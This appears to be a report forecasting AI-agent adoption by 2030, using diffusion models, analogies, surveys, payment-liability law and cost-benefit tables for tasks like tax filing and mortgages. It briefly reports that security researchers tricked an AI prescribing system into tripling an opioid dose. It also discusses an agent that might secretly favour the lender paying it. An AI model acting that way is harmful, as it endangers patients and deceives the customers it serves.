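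In the early years F(t) is close to zero, so the number of people who join each year is roughly m × p. A ceiling (m) of 10 percent with p = 0.03 and a ceiling of 60 percent with p = 0.005 both give 0.3 percent of the population a year. Early data therefore give an estimate of m × p, but not of m or p separately. The ceiling can be estimated only once growth starts to slow, which happens after year 6 in the low-ceiling case.

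The model also wouldn't fit several of the American cases. Its curve shows everyone who has ever adopted, so it can't fall, but telehealth's share of Medicare visits fell from 41 percent to about 6 percent. The model also doesn't account for an employer adopting on behalf of thousands of workers, or for a law that suddenly increases the number of potential adopters.

Researchers have fitted the curve to many products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 applications from 15 articles. They related the fitted values to the type of innovation, the country, and how each researcher set up and estimated the model, because the setup and estimation method can change p and q even for the same product. According to later research reviewed by Goodwin and colleagues, estimates from records that stop before sales peak tend to be too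 low for p and too high for q.

### Forecasts by analogy

Goodwin and colleagues used American sales figures for consumer electronics to test whether older products are a good guide to newer ones. They fitted Bass curves to 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, then used the resulting values of p and q to forecast yearly sales of 21 products launched after 1995, including digital cameras and smartphones. They measured error as the average miss divided by the product's mean yearly sales, so a 50 percent error for a product that averages 10 million sales a year means an average miss of 5 million units a year.

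| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14% |
| The best single older product, known only afterwards | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar older products | 53% |
| The single most similar older product | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two studies | 69% and 103% |

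Forecasting from the most similar product was not significantly better than forecasting from one picked at random, even though the researchers had scored every product on 13 features, including price, portability and whether it recorded pictures. Using more products improved the forecasts, but going beyond five or six made little further difference.

These errors also understate those of a real forecast, because Goodwin and colleagues calculated each new product's ceiling from sales that a real forecaster could not have seen. They did this to compare methods for choosing p and q, so the test leaves out errors in forecasting the ceiling, the number that matters most for AI agents. On the other hand, errors in yearly sales are usually larger than errors in the total number of owners, since a forecast that puts the peak a year early is wrong about sales in both years, but those errors largely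 cancel in the total.

Choosing a past product of the same type doesn't make an analogy reliable. Goodwin and colleagues examined published values for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to household appliances, and found no significant difference in p or q between the groups. There is therefore little reason to expect robo-advisors and AI agents to have similar adoption curves just because both are software that makes decisions.

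The newer electronics also spread faster. Forecasts based on the older products underestimated q by 0.26 on average, even after adjusting for the length of each sales record. Adding 0.26 to the usual q of 0.38 would cut the time for half of eventual adopters to join from about six and a half years to under five. Forecasts based on old products may therefore underestimate how fast AI agents will spread, and they don't predict how many people will eventually adopt them.

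People who forecast by analogy often think of one comparable case and assume the new one will go the same way. They rarely use a curve. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing it only with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

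Green and Armstrong tested a more disciplined procedure. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, each with three to six possible outcomes. One group simply predicted the outcomes. The other listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was and noted how it ended. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

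Choosing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Experts who could think of at least two similar cases, and had direct experience of the closest, reached 60 percent, but that figure rests on only 23 forecasts. In 22 other cases, experts' predictions differed from what their own analogies implied. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while following the analogies would have been right 45 percent of the time.

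The study supports using several analogies and sticking to them, which is somewhat encouraging for a forecaster who has five. But it tested forecasts of conflicts that had only a few possible outcomes, and predicting whether nurses will strike is easier than predicting whether 10 or 60 percent of people will use a product. Green and Armstrong cite one earlier test closer to marketing, in which a structured method of using past cases predicted sales during promotions no better than an expert buyer did.

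*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviewed the main ways to forecast adoption of new durable goods and concluded that managers' judgement, customer surveys and growth curves are each inadequate alone. It also found that forecasters almost always publish a single number instead of a range with probabilities. A range doesn't help if the assumptions behind it are wrong, as with Deloitte's forecast of $5 to 7 trillion for robo-advisors.

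### What stated intentions predict

Surveys ask people directly, so they seem to avoid the problem of choosing an analogy. Market researchers usually ask how likely someone is to buy a product within some number of months, on a scale from "definitely will" to "definitely will not". In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, Morwitz (2012) reviewed 60 years of research and found that the answers are correlated with later purchases but predict them imperfectly. More people plan to buy and then don't than buy without having planned to, because many things can stop a planned purchase, from a lost job to a disappointing product.

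People's stated intentions to buy predict sales best for familiar products. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested four ways of turning these intentions into forecasts for cars and wireless telephone service. Combining the four gave errors about a third smaller than extending past sales did. However, forecasters can only extend past sales for a product that already has them.

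The 2007 version of *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, first version 1997) found that intentions tracked purchases more closely for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for specific brands than for whole categories. By these findings, a survey that asks whether people would ever let "an AI agent" shop for them should be less reliable on all three counts, because it concerns a new product, sets no time limit and names no brand.

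A forecaster could try to correct for overstated demand in surveys by dividing it by a standard factor, but Direct File shows how hard that factor is to choose. In the most realistic survey, 15 percent of respondents picked Direct File. That was 17 times the share of eligible households that went on to use it, but only 3 times the share among eligible people who had probably heard of it. To choose a factor for an AI agent, a forecaster would have to know in advance how many people will have heard of the agent, whether it will work for them and how long it will stay on the market.

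### A back-test on the five cases

The five services allow a rough test of forecasting by analogy. Suppose a forecaster had to predict each service's volume share knowing only the shares of the other four. The simplest method is to average those four shares.

| Service | Actual share | Average of the other four | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisors | 2% | 27% | +25 |
| Target-date funds | 45% | 16% | −29 |
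| Tax software | 40% | 18% | −23 |
| Online mortgages | 17% | 23% | +6 |
| Telehealth | 6% | 26% | +20 |

The forecasts miss by an average of 20.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the average share of 22 percent. The forecast for robo-advisors is more than 13 times too high. Ignoring the other cases and guessing 10 percent every time would have missed by an average of only 17 points, although only hindsight shows that 10 was a good guess.

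This failure is partly arithmetic. Each service's forecast is the average of the other four shares, so the service with the smallest share always gets the highest forecast, and the one with the largest gets the lowest. The test mainly measures how widely the five shares differ, and they differ so much that any single average will be badly wrong for most of them.

Sorting the services by who chose them should improve the forecasts, since that factor has the best evidence behind it. If we drop target-date funds, which employers chose, and predict each of the other four services from the remaining three, the average error is 16 percentage points, compared with 18 for the cruder method on the same four. Nearly half of the remaining error comes from tax software, for which the forecast would have been 8 percent and the actual figure was 40. Knowing that customers choose a service for themselves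 still leaves a very wide range for its uptake, from 2 to 40 percent.

These figures measure different things, so the test is even less reliable than it looks. The target-date fund figure is a share of the money in workplace plans that Vanguard runs, while the robo-advisor figure covers all US retail investments. Tax software's 40 percent measures self-service, not delegation, and the mortgage figure is a peak from a year of low interest rates.

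The same forecast can be too high or too low depending on the denominator. A forecast of 26 percent for telehealth looks far too high compared with its 6 percent share of Medicare's outpatient visits, but it is 17 points below telehealth's 43 percent share of mental health claims. If the forecast had been for patients instead of visits, it would have been almost right, because 23 percent of Medicare Part B patients had a remote visit in 2025.

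The services had also been available for different lengths of time. Tax software had been on sale for about a decade in 1993, when it handled under 8 percent of returns. At that point, its uptake would have looked similar to that of robo-advisors and telehealth.

### How fast people took up generative AI

One objection to all of these methods is that the five cases are the wrong comparison. AI improves quickly, people can talk to it, and a single product covers many tasks, whereas a robo-advisor only manages a portfolio. On this view, the right comparisons are general technologies such as the computer and the internet.

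The evidence on speed supports the objection. Bick and colleagues copied the wording of US government surveys from the 1980s onwards to ask about generative AI as the Census Bureau had asked about computers. They dated each technology from its first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The table's figures for generative AI come from their tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which covers Americans aged 18 to 64.

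| Technology | Early user share | Later user share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | 45% after about 2 years | 62% after about 3.5 years |

Generative AI took about half as long as the internet to reach 60 percent adoption. In *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, the polling company Verasight estimates that people took up AI about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s.

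Cost explains some of generative AI's lead over the computer and the internet. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and an internet user needed a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. In their 2024 surveys, Bick and colleagues found that generative AI's lead over the computer came almost entirely from use outside work, where 34 percent of people used it after two years, compared with 5 percent for computers after three. At work, where employers pay for the equipment, the shares were 27 and 25 percent. In the published version of the study, which uses revised figures, AI was also ahead at work, but by a smaller margin than overall.

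Measured adoption speed also depends on the starting date. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's uptake look even slower. Generative AI also arrived in a country where nearly everyone was already online, so its fast uptake is partly due to earlier technologies.

The tracker doesn't yet show where uptake will level off. Uptake rose by about 2.4 percentage points a quarter between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and by about 2.5 points a quarter over the following year. In the Bass model, growth always peaks before half of the eventual adopters have joined. If growth was still at its peak when uptake was in the fifties, the model would put the ceiling above 100 percent of adults, which is impossible, even though this is one of the best-measured technologies on record. Either growth will soon slow sharply or the model doesn't fit.

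A user share also includes people who asked a chatbot one question last month. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, so about 15 percent of working-age adults are daily users. Pew Research Center's lower figure of 49 percent covers adults of all ages and counts only chatbot use.

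### Whether quality was the obstacle

The standard reply to the objection is that faster improvement would not have brought the older services more customers, because poor quality was not what kept people away. In the clearest case, Wealthfront's algorithm generally invested better than the people who tried its free advice tool, yet nearly half of them never became clients. Tax software, similarly, makes as few arithmetic errors as a paid preparer.

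In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. They compared the answers with "exposure scores", which estimate how much of a job AI could technically help with. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores implied, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs used it more.

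Use also varied widely among people who did the same work. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only one in six occupations and no tasks exceeded 70 percent. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The technology was equally capable for everyone who did a given task, so capability can't explain why some of them used it and others didn't.

One weakness of this reply is that an index portfolio was already about as good in 2015 as it is now, so robo-advisors had little room to improve at their main job. Agents still make mistakes that customers would have to pay for, and delegating becomes more worthwhile with each mistake avoided. Quality may therefore be holding back agents even though it did not hold back robo-advisors. The review of 136 experiments on attitudes to AI found that performance was among the strongest influences on whether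 people accept it.

The quality of a service also depends on what it can't do. Wealthy savers wanted answers about tax and estates that the algorithm didn't offer, so most robo-advisors added human advisers. An AI that can discuss a will or explain a market fall might do some of that work at a fraction of the price. But customers in the German savings bank experiment seemed to want a person involved for comfort, and nobody has yet shown that a conversational AI gives the same comfort when savings are at stake.

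The breadth of AI products is the most convincing part of the objection, because one set-up can serve many tasks. An agent that takes two hours to set up and saves a net 15 minutes per use would take eight years to recover the set-up time if it did only one yearly task. If the same set-up served ten yearly tasks, the agent would recover that time within the first year. No robo-advisor or tax program could spread its set-up time over so many different tasks.

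Some evidence suggests that people who use AI for one task go on to use it for others. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Personal enthusiasm might explain this pattern, so Bick and colleagues also looked at influences on workplace use that were unrelated to people's private interests. These influences also predicted use outside work. The researchers suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then find further uses for it.

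So the objection is right about how soon people will try AI, and forecasts based on robo-advisors or online mortgages would have been much too low. It is less convincing about delegation. Workers who spread AI from one task to the next were mostly using it to help with work they still controlled, such as writing and analysing data. The obstacles to letting an agent spend money include who pays for a mistake and whether shops will accept the agent, and a better model does not by itself reduce either. The 62 percent who use generative AI are better compared with people who looked up share prices online in 2000 than with robo-advisor clients.

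## Which decisions people are likely to hand to AI agents

The delegation inequality can be worked out for seven decisions: reordering household goods, booking a trip, filing a simple tax return, rebalancing savings, refinancing a mortgage, renewing a prescription and buying a home. The hardest term to estimate is L, the customer's loss from an error, because it depends on the law as well as the mistake.

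### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for one pair of running shoes and it orders four pairs for $600. In the United States, her chance of getting the money back depends on how the agent paid.

Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a stolen card. The customer loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she tells it later but within 60 days of the statement. After those 60 days, there is no limit on new losses.

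These limits probably don't help the shoe buyer. Under official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a customer who gives someone her card to use is "fully liable" if that person exceeds her permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. She might lose $50 if a thief spent $600, but she could lose all of it if an agent spent the same amount after misreading her request.

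Lawyers disagree about how firmly this rule covers software. It refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, although the company that runs it is an organisation. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats the matter as largely settled in the banks' favour. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank lobby, says it is uncertain how the rules apply but warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns banks that agents could "dramatically increase" their liability.

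Credit cards offer more protection. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps losses from unauthorised use at $50 and has a similar exception for someone who exceeds the cardholder's permission. But a cardholder can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes, and that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to claim that the goods were not delivered as agreed. Merchants with too many disputes risk penalties from their card processors, so they have a reason to turn agents away.

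The shopper might also try to recover her money from the agent's maker. US payment law doesn't settle such claims, so the outcome would depend on what she asked for and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket meets every instruction but is nearly useless. People at the bankers' symposium behind the white paper doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, because suing is expensive and most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions.

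Banks are protecting themselves. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in force since 24 November 2026, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Wells Fargo can also block such tools, and some banks already do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). One difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

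California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Regulation E limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments, and a contract can't raise that limit. So the banks' new terms will matter less if regulators or courts decide that an agent's mistake is an unauthorised payment.

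Federal regulators have offered little guidance on AI agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, left agents out of their new guidance on model risk, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Card networks have done more. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify each user's instruction and keep records of it. Its October 2026 rules added duties for these companies but no separate dispute process, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute-management software.

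### Mistakes in tax, investing and medicine

An agent can also make a costly mistake without buying anything, such as an error on a tax return. The taxpayer owes any tax the agent missed, plus interest. In the US, the IRS can add a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment if the taxpayer was negligent or the error was large. A paid preparer who takes an unreasonable position on a return can owe $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is larger, and more for reckless or deliberate errors. A company that supplies only software usually faces neither penalty.

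On a simple return, a missed credit can cost a customer more than a penalty. If an agent understates her tax by $2,000, a 20 percent penalty costs her $400. If it misses a $1,500 credit, she loses it all unless she notices and amends the return, normally within three years. The penalty doesn't apply to overpayments, so she has to catch a missed credit herself.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires registered advisers, including robo-advisors, to act in their clients' best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. Clients can't waive this duty. They still bear market losses, but an adviser whose software departs from the agreed strategy may have to compensate them. A saver who lets a general-purpose agent trade in her own brokerage account has no adviser to hold responsible, and it is unclear whether American financial regulators have authority over such agents. This difference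 favours agents that work inside an advisory firm over agents that savers connect to their own accounts.

Medicine has the strictest rules, because only licensed professionals may prescribe. A waiver like the one Utah gave Doctronic lasts one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare, so Doctronic will need another waiver or a change in the law to continue through 2030. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration approved it and the state authorised it.

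Within weeks of Doctronic's launch, security researchers got its system to triple a patient's opioid dose, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Utah's trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, but the result suggests that the error rate in a small, supervised trial may understate the risk from people who try to trick the system.

### Guarantees against agents' errors

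Some companies promise to pay for mistakes. Intuit has long offered to cover penalties and interest that result from TurboTax's calculation errors. The offer costs Intuit little because such errors are rare, and it doesn't cover questions of judgement.

American Express announced a broader guarantee in April 2026. Under the terms in its *The next generation of commerce*, the company would refund a purchase that differed from what the cardholder had approved, along with reasonable related costs. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a record of the approved request, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase. American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" product. In May the company still described the guarantee as a future service.

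Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, said the company's promise to insure purchases made by AI agents is meant to increase spending on its cards (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). He also said that agent commerce had probably produced as many press releases as transactions so far, so the market the company was promising to insure was still very small.

### Reordering household goods

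Suppose a family orders $80 of household goods online each month. An agent run by the shop saves 10 minutes per order, worth $3.60 at the Treasury's rate of $21.60 an hour, and finds prices $1 lower. The service is free. Reading the order notice takes 2 minutes ($0.72). Three orders in a hundred include a wrong item, which takes 20 minutes ($7.20) to return for a refund. These figures are invented but plausible.

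- **Gains:** wH + G = $3.60 + $1.00 = $4.60
- **Costs:** F + wS + pL = $0 + $0.72 + 0.03 × $7.20 = $0.94

The household gains $3.66 per order, so a half-hour set-up ($10.80) pays for itself on the third order. The guarantee adds little to this gain, which would fall only to $3.13 if the shop refused refunds and each wrong item cost the household $25.

The main obstacle to letting AI agents reorder household goods is that the gain is small, about $44 a year. Many people already get the same detergent every month through an ordinary subscription. Amazon's Dash buttons also made reordering easy, and they failed.

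Automatic bill payment is the most informative past case because it handles frequent, repetitive purchases. Its share of household bills rose by only about 9 percentage points in 19 years. However, Forrester found that the few people who were comfortable with agents making payments on their own mostly had routine, cheap purchases in mind.

About 11 percent of Americans said they would let an agent buy groceries, and 32 percent of Accenture's respondents would let one make the final choice before they paid. Based on these surveys, if 10 to 32 percent of online shoppers used agents for household goods in 2030, and each let them handle 20 to 40 percent of their spending on those goods, agents would handle roughly 2 to 13 percent of all online spending on household goods. Survey respondents usually overstate their demand, so the actual figure is more likely to be in the lower half of that range.

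### Refinancing a mortgage

An agent that refinanced mortgages could save each customer far more. Suppose a homeowner has a $306,000 loan, the average in Zhang and colleagues' study, and an agent gets quotes from a dozen lenders and finds her a rate 0.10 percentage points lower than she would have found herself. The study estimated that referred home buyers overpaid by about twice that much. She would save $306 a year, or $1,530 over five years, ignoring the principal she repays.

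The agent also saves her 8 hours ($172.80). It charges $200, and checking its work takes 3 hours ($64.80). There is a 2 percent chance that it picks a loan with a flaw that costs her $4,000, such as a fee it overlooked.

- **Gains:** wH + G = $172.80 + $1,530 = $1,702.80
- **Costs:** F + wS + pL = $200 + $64.80 + $80 = $344.80

She comes out $1,358 ahead. The agent would still be worth using if it made such mistakes on a third of loans, so better accuracy is unlikely to decide uptake.

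The result depends much more on who pays the agent. If lenders paid it a commission, the borrower's fee would be zero, but the agent might recommend the lender that paid most. If it then found her no better rate than she could get alone, her gains would fall to $172.80 and her costs to $144.80, leaving a benefit of only $28. A human estate agent who takes money from someone other than the buyer has to disclose it. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that an AI agent's undisclosed loyalties could count as deception, but a borrower would have to discover them before she could complain.

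A borrower can't hand the whole job of getting a loan to an AI agent. Many laws require lenders to give disclosures to the consumer but don't settle whether giving them to her agent is enough. Most lenders will probably still want her to read and sign the documents herself.

Online mortgage lenders are the most informative past case. By the highest estimate, their share of lending rose by 13 percentage points in eleven years, or about 1.2 points a year. If AI agents acting for borrowers grew at that rate from almost nothing, they would handle about 5 percent of refinancing loans by 2030. Their share could be higher if interest rates fell and many people refinanced at once.

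Lenders' own agents could spread much faster, as automated underwriting did. But they don't choose a loan for the borrower, so the forecasts below leave them out.

### The other five decisions

The table gives estimates of the terms for the other five decisions, compared with a person doing the job herself. The tax row repeats the example used earlier to introduce the inequality. The savings row covers a year of rebalancing for a $50,000 portfolio at a robo-advisor's usual fee of 0.25 percent. The prescription row uses the $4 fee that Doctronic charges, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The other inputs are rough guesses.

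| Decision | Hours saved, H | Quality, G | Fee, F | Hours checking, S | Error rate, p | Cost of error, L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a $1,200 trip | 3 | $20 | $0 | 1 | 4% | $600 | $39 |
| Filing a simple tax return | 6 | $20 | $20 | 2 | 5% | $1,500 | $11 |
| Rebalancing savings | 2 | $50 | $125 | 0.5 | 1% | $1,000 | −$53 |
| Renewing a prescription | 1.5 | $10 | $4 | 0.25 | 0.5% | $3,000 | $18 |
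| Buying a home | 40 | $1,000 | $500 | 20 | 10% | $30,000 | −$2,068 |

**Trips** would benefit most from an error guarantee. If a full refund left the traveller with only an hour of paperwork after a mistake, her gain from using an agent would rise from $39 to $62. For household goods, a refund is worth about 53 cents an order. But travellers often make vague requests, such as a nice hotel near the beach, and American Express may not cover mistakes on those.

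Choosing a portfolio could justify an agent's fee. An extra 2 percentage points of expected return, Reher and Sokolinski's figure, would be worth $1,000 a year on $50,000. Rebalancing doesn't justify the fee, because a target-date fund does it for almost nothing.

Handing **prescription renewals** to an AI agent would be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have to arrange an appointment, but a patient whose clinic renews her prescription after one message would gain almost nothing.

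**Buying a home** has the largest potential loss. A buyer who gets the wrong house might spend $30,000 selling it and moving again. She also usually pays by bank wire, which has weaker protection than a card. Goodwin explains that a wire the customer never authorised can still bind her if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

### A forecast for 2030

The volume shares in the next table are this reference's own estimates for the United States. An agent counts if it makes the choices and carries out the task, even if the customer approves the last step. Software that only follows fixed rules, such as a target-date fund, doesn't count. The ranges are wide because predictions of each past service from the other four were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Each range should contain the true figure about two times in three.

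| Decision | Most informative past case | Likely route | Volume share by 2030 | Observation that would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering household goods | Automatic bill payment | Opt-in, through a shop's own agent | 2–13% of online spending on them | Amazon or Walmart offers an agent to every customer at checkout |
| Booking a trip | Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | Opt-in | 1–6% of online travel spending | A large card company pays claims for vague requests |
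| Filing a simple tax return | Tax software | Default in software people already use | 13–40% of simple returns | TurboTax makes its agents the standard way to file |
| Rebalancing savings | Robo-advisors | Behind the scenes at an adviser or broker | 1–5% of retail assets | Vanguard or Schwab lets an agent manage existing clients' portfolios |
| Refinancing a mortgage | Online mortgages | Opt-in | 1–5% of refinancing loans | Large lenders give firm quotes to outside agents |
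| Renewing a prescription | Telehealth | Behind the scenes at a clinic | 0.1–3% of renewals for long-term drugs | A large state permanently allows AI renewals |
| Buying a home | Online mortgages for home purchases | Behind the scenes at an estate agency | Under 1% of purchases | A brokerage compensates buyers for its agent's mistakes |

Tax has the highest range, even though the agent's net gain is only $11, because people who already use tax software wouldn't have to look for an agent. Software handles about 40 percent of US returns. If software makers turned agents on for between a third and all of their customers, agents would prepare 13 to 40 percent of returns. The range for simple returns could be higher because it leaves out agents that work for paid preparers. Taxpayers would still have to sign their returns.

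The range for trips comes partly from Perplexity's Comet browser, whose technology-minded early users asked for a booking in fewer than a tenth of their requests about flights or lodging. The general public will probably book through agents less often than that unless agents improve considerably. The range for savings assumes that agents do between half as well and a little over twice as well as robo-advisors, which hold 2 percent of retail assets after more than a decade.

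AI's national share of prescription renewals is limited by how many states allow it. Utah has about 1 percent of the US population, so if AI handled a tenth of renewals there and none elsewhere, its national share would be about 0.1 percent. If states with a third of the population allowed it and AI handled a tenth of renewals there, its share would be about 3 percent. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have waiver programmes similar to Utah's.

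Decisions to prescribe controlled drugs will likely take longer to hand to AI agents. Even human clinicians rely on a temporary rule to prescribe these drugs remotely without first seeing the patient in person, and that rule expires on 31 December 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026).

### Published forecasts for agent shopping

Published forecasts for shopping agents are higher. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* predicts that agents will account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030. The consultancy Bain forecasts a share of 15 to 25 percent of online sales in its *2030 Forecast* (2025). The training company AI CERTs reports that McKinsey, also a consultancy, has a scenario of $900 billion to $1 trillion, but this summary is the weakest of the three sources.

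| Forecaster | Interest in the subject | What counts | US forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Sells research and banking services to investors and companies | Sales through assistants that search, compare and anticipate purchases | $190–385 billion, about 10% of online retail in the likely case |
| Bain | Advises retailers | Sales that agents "initiate, influence or complete" | $300–500 billion, 15–25% of online retail |
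| McKinsey | Advises retailers and banks | Purchases that agents organise, excluding services and ticketing | $900 billion–$1 trillion, 18% of consumer retail spending |

None of these firms loses money if its forecast is too high, and consultancies can sell advice to retailers who fear being left behind. These incentives are a reason to look closely at the forecasts' definitions, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

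Morgan Stanley's and Bain's dollar figures and percentages imply online sales of $1.9 to $2 trillion in 2030, so the two firms disagree only about the agents' share. Bain's wording may explain part of the gap. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Bain excludes purchases in which AI helped only with search or recommendations. But Bain still counts sales that an agent influenced without completing, and influencing a sale is hard to distinguish from recommending a product.

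McKinsey's 18 percent is a share of a much larger total than Bain's similar-looking forecast. The implied total is about $5 trillion to $5.6 trillion of consumer spending, which must include most purchases in physical shops. Unless agents handle many of those purchases, McKinsey's scenario would have them handling 45 to 50 percent of the $2 trillion of online sales, two to three times Bain's forecast.

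Morgan Stanley also expects nearly half of online shoppers to use agents by 2030, according to Briefly's *Nearly half of online shoppers will use AI agents by 2030*. If half of shoppers produced 10 percent of sales through agents and spent as much as everyone else, they would delegate about a fifth of their online spending on average. That is at the bottom of the 20 to 40 percent range assumed above for household goods, which should be among the easiest purchases to delegate. The user share is therefore the more optimistic part of the forecast, and it is well above the 32 percent in Accenture's survey.

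Morgan Stanley expects agents to add as much as $115 billion to online sales. Much of the other spending through agents would have happened online anyway. Similarly, Vanguard's hybrid service grew partly by taking in clients from its older advice programme. A shop that moved its regular customers to its own agent could report rapid growth in the agent's use without persuading many people to trust an unfamiliar agent.

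A JPMorgan Payments executive told American Banker that fully autonomous purchases would appear first on merchants' own websites, through the merchants' own agents (*Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*). Those agents already have the customer's saved card and address, and the merchant can refund its own mistakes. But they are less likely than independent agents to tell the customer that a competitor is cheaper.
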